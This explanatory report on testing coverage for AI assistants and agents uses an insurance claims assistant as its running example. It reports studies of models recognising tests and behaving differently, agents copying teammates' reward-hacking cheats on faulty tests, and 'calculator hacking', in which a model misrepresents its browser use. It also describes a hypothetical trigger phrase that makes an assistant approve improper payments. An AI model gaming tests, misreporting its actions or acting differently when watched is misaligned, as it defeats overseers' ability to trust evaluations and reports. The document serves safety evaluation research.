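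Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, examined the model's internal activity instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Software then labels each feature in words. The researchers ran ten benchmarks through a small Llama model and measured how strongly each concept was active compared with the average concept.

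Coverage was very uneven. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts. Many of the least-covered concepts concerned the assistant's own conduct, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to role-play. About 1 percent of the concepts (314) were missing from all ten benchmarks.

The labels make these gaps much easier to act on than a list of inactive neurons. But many concepts are irrelevant to a given benchmark. For the Llama model, another language model judged only 5 to 35 percent of concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. Also, if the autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the method cannot show that the concept is missing.

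### How often something new will go wrong

The insurer can use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance of a kind of failure it has not yet seen. Developers check such estimates repeatedly and stop testing when they look low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence limit unreliable. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often developers check it or when they stop testing.

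They tried it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified the sessions that contained failures, and clustering sorted the failures into 538 categories. They then drew sessions at random and updated the limit after each one. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 10 percent of future sessions would contain a new kind of failure.

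That is a modest result for so much testing. The initial value of about 15 percent is the overall failure rate, because every failure is new at the start. Three thousand sessions lowered this only to a bound of just under 10 percent for new kinds of failure. This is partly because the categories were so fine, with 538 of them for at most 1,033 failed sessions.

Labelling is also expensive. Li and colleagues used a cheap automated labeller and checked a sample of its results, which required only 896 reference labels but 8,943 sessions.

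The method assumes that developers draw test sessions independently from the same distribution as future use, or know how the two distributions differ. It also treats all failures alike, so deleting a customer's database counts the same as misnaming a file.

### Users who look for failures

These estimates assume that how often a condition occurs does not depend on whether the system fails in it. This is reasonable for the shuttle, because snow doesn't become more common when the shuttle handles it badly, but not for a language model, because some users benefit from its mistakes and look for them.

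Suppose an odd phrase makes the claims assistant approve payments it should refuse, and one message in a million contains the phrase by chance. At 10,000 messages a day, the insurer would make one such payment every 100 days. If someone posts the phrase online, the insurer might make 50 a day. The exposure of that cell would rise 5,000-fold without any change to the assistant.

The team therefore can't use past frequency to decide how much such a cell matters. It should assume that somebody will find the weakness and estimate how much harm each success can do. With a limit of €1,000 per payment, 50 payments in a day could cost up to €50,000. A general agent with access to email, files and the web may have no such limit.

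### Ten trillion orders of tool use

An agent's actions also depend on what it did earlier in the task. If an agent calls one of 20 tools at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of tool calls. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank can simulate 100 conversations with its customer-service agents in under ten minutes. At ten conversations a minute, running every sequence once would take about two million years.

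Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs needed. There are only 400 ordered pairs of consecutive tools, and a ten-step run contains nine pairs, so 45 runs could in theory cover them all. Covering all triples would take at least 1,000 runs. But the agent chooses the order of tools, so testers can only try to create tasks that lead it to use a particular order. Some dangerous combinations also involve steps far apart, such as reading a malicious web page at step two and sending an email at step nine.

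AgentAssay defines five kinds of coverage for agents. They count the tools used, the paths taken, the states reached, the extreme values given to tools and the language models tested. Tool coverage is easy to calculate but shows little, because one trivial call covers a tool.

Path coverage is more informative, but nobody knows the total number of paths. AgentAssay suggests estimating it with a formula from ecology:

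total ≈ d + f₁² / (2f₂),

where d is the number of different paths observed, f₁ the number observed once and f₂ the number observed twice. Suppose 200 runs of the claims assistant follow 120 different paths, with 90 appearing once and 15 twice. The estimated total is 120 + 8,100/30 = 390, so coverage is 31 percent. Ecologists treat this formula as a lower limit on the number of species, so true coverage is probably lower. For a general agent, nearly every path may be unique. Then f₂ is close to zero and the estimate is useless.

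A test can cover a path without revealing the faults on it. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that maps how conversations with a narrow agent can proceed and then tests the limits of each path. On average, it detected 28 of 32 faults seeded in the agents' instructions, but only 17 of 29 seeded in their tools. Agents often ignored a wrong value from a tool and inferred the right one from the conversation, so the fault did not affect the result. This is another case of the propagation problem. Such a fault could still cause harm when the conversation doesn't contain the right value.

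The ordinary code around the model, which reads its responses, runs the tools and tracks progress, needs tests too. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) seeded faults in ten agent programs and found that the developers' own tests missed about two-thirds of the faults in code that depends on the model's output. Conventional code coverage can at least help developers find the parts of this code that no test runs.

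### Tests that models recognise

If a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each, then "test or real use" is an attribute of its domain. Ordinary tests fill only the "test" bin, however many tasks and languages they include.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 percent of the time. For agents' transcripts, the highest rate was 95 percent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reproduced the effect in 37 open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

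Removing a few phrases that reveal a test may not be enough to hide it from a model. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models rely heavily on such phrases, while larger ones draw more on the context.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. The model classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py".

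EvalDetectBench deliberately measures only whether models can recognise a test, which doesn't prove that they behave differently in one. But in up to 27 percent of the samples from two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. A good result on such tests may therefore not carry over to ordinary conversations.

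### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a way to make tests more representative. They randomly sample recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next response, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests at a rate much closer to its rate for real conversations.

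Developers can also check the method's predictions after release. Williams and colleagues applied it to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. On the types that a set of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the replays were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the prompts.

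For GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system rather than from changes in what users asked.

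Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the tools' responses depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate those responses. When the model had little information, a second model mistook the simulated responses for real recordings in 11.6 percent of comparisons. When it had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

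Outside researchers lack access to private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. That is surprisingly good for old data, although the comparison covered only chats with OpenAI's models.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

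Even a million replays are too few for the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before any occur. Their method relies on the fact that a model's responses vary, so a prompt that looks safe may still have a small chance of producing a harmful response. They call this chance the elicitation probability. The method works like this:

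1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from those expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each.
3. Take the ten highest and fit a curve to how the maximum grows with the number of prompts.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected after release.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n,

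−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ,

where c and k are constants estimated from the data. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although the riskiest of the 1,000 tested did so only about once in 10,000.

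Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword rather than of useful instructions in general.

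The most important assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their prompts in response to the model. Their largest simulated deployments had a few hundred thousand prompts, while popular systems receive billions a day. A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), shows that forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack, so the method can make up for a small sample but not for one that leaves out a kind of input.

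*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate small probabilities directly. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 that a single prompt produces a harmful response.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. Software generates the prompts from random numbers, and they state that the results are reference measures, not estimates of how often such responses occur in real use. These figures can help developers compare two models, but an insurer could not use them to predict failures per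 10,000 claims.

### What other agents have done

Tests of a single agent also leave out what the agents around it are doing. In many systems, agents read and build on one another's work, so an agent's input includes other agents' output and the record of whether anyone accepted it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 percent among those that saw only honest work.

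A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the shared record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44 percent in the first row is much higher than the 7 percent for agents working alone. Another experiment may explain the difference. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. A table of tasks and languages would put both versions of the instructions in the same cell.

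Rejected cheats still influenced other agents. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment, the number of cheats among 80 agents fell from 61 without a warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Results also depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second, so a tester who had used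 only that problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

Once engineers know about this influence, they can add it to the table. For the claims assistant, an attribute for other agents' visible work could have four values: none, honest work only, an accepted violation and a rejected violation. The number of cells would rise from 864 to 3,456, but a pairwise array could still have as few as 24 tests.

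Statistical limits are harder to fix. The rule of three assumes independent tests, and 256 agents that copy one another provide far fewer than 256 independent tests. If a single cheat can influence the whole network, counting the network as one test may be safer. Li and colleagues leave groups of interacting agents to future work for the same reason.

### A narrow assistant and a general one

Coverage suits the claims assistant because its makers control much of its environment. They can take attributes from claim forms and estimate exposure from past messages. If they run 22 tests in each cell, as the shuttle team would to catch a one-in-ten failure, they need about 19,000 tests in all. At ten simulated conversations a minute, that takes about 32 hours.

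Ordinary code can also restrict what the assistant does. If the assistant takes five steps and uses one of six tools at each, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences. If the code requires it to look up the policy first, finish with a payment or referral, and use only the other three tools in the three steps between, 54 sequences remain. The code can also enforce the €1,000 limit whatever the model writes.

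This picture is still optimistic. The in-car assistants in STELLAR are also narrow, yet a more detailed list of features produced over 11 million combinations. Nubank's simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before customers encountered them, but in the simulations, tools that change an account returned invented responses. The bank uses the simulations to improve its agents and bases release decisions on results with real customers.

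For a general assistant, coverage is useful mainly for finding gaps. Bohacek and colleagues' list of missing concepts gives developers specific things to test, and HELM's list of omissions shows readers where the scores do not apply. Random replays can also reveal problems that nobody put on a list. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replays would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show that behavior.

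A coverage percentage for a general assistant is more likely to mislead. The developer could report that its tests used every tool and filled every cell, even if the model recognised every test as a test and always worked alone. The percentage would also not account for users who deliberately look for weaknesses. An assessor should accept it only as a description of the tests.

The claims assistant can lose its advantages quickly. If the insurer gives it a browser, any web page can become part of its input. If repair garages start sending estimates through their own agents, the insurer no longer controls who writes to it or what those agents have learned from one another. Either change would require a new attribute list and new tests, even if the model stayed the same.
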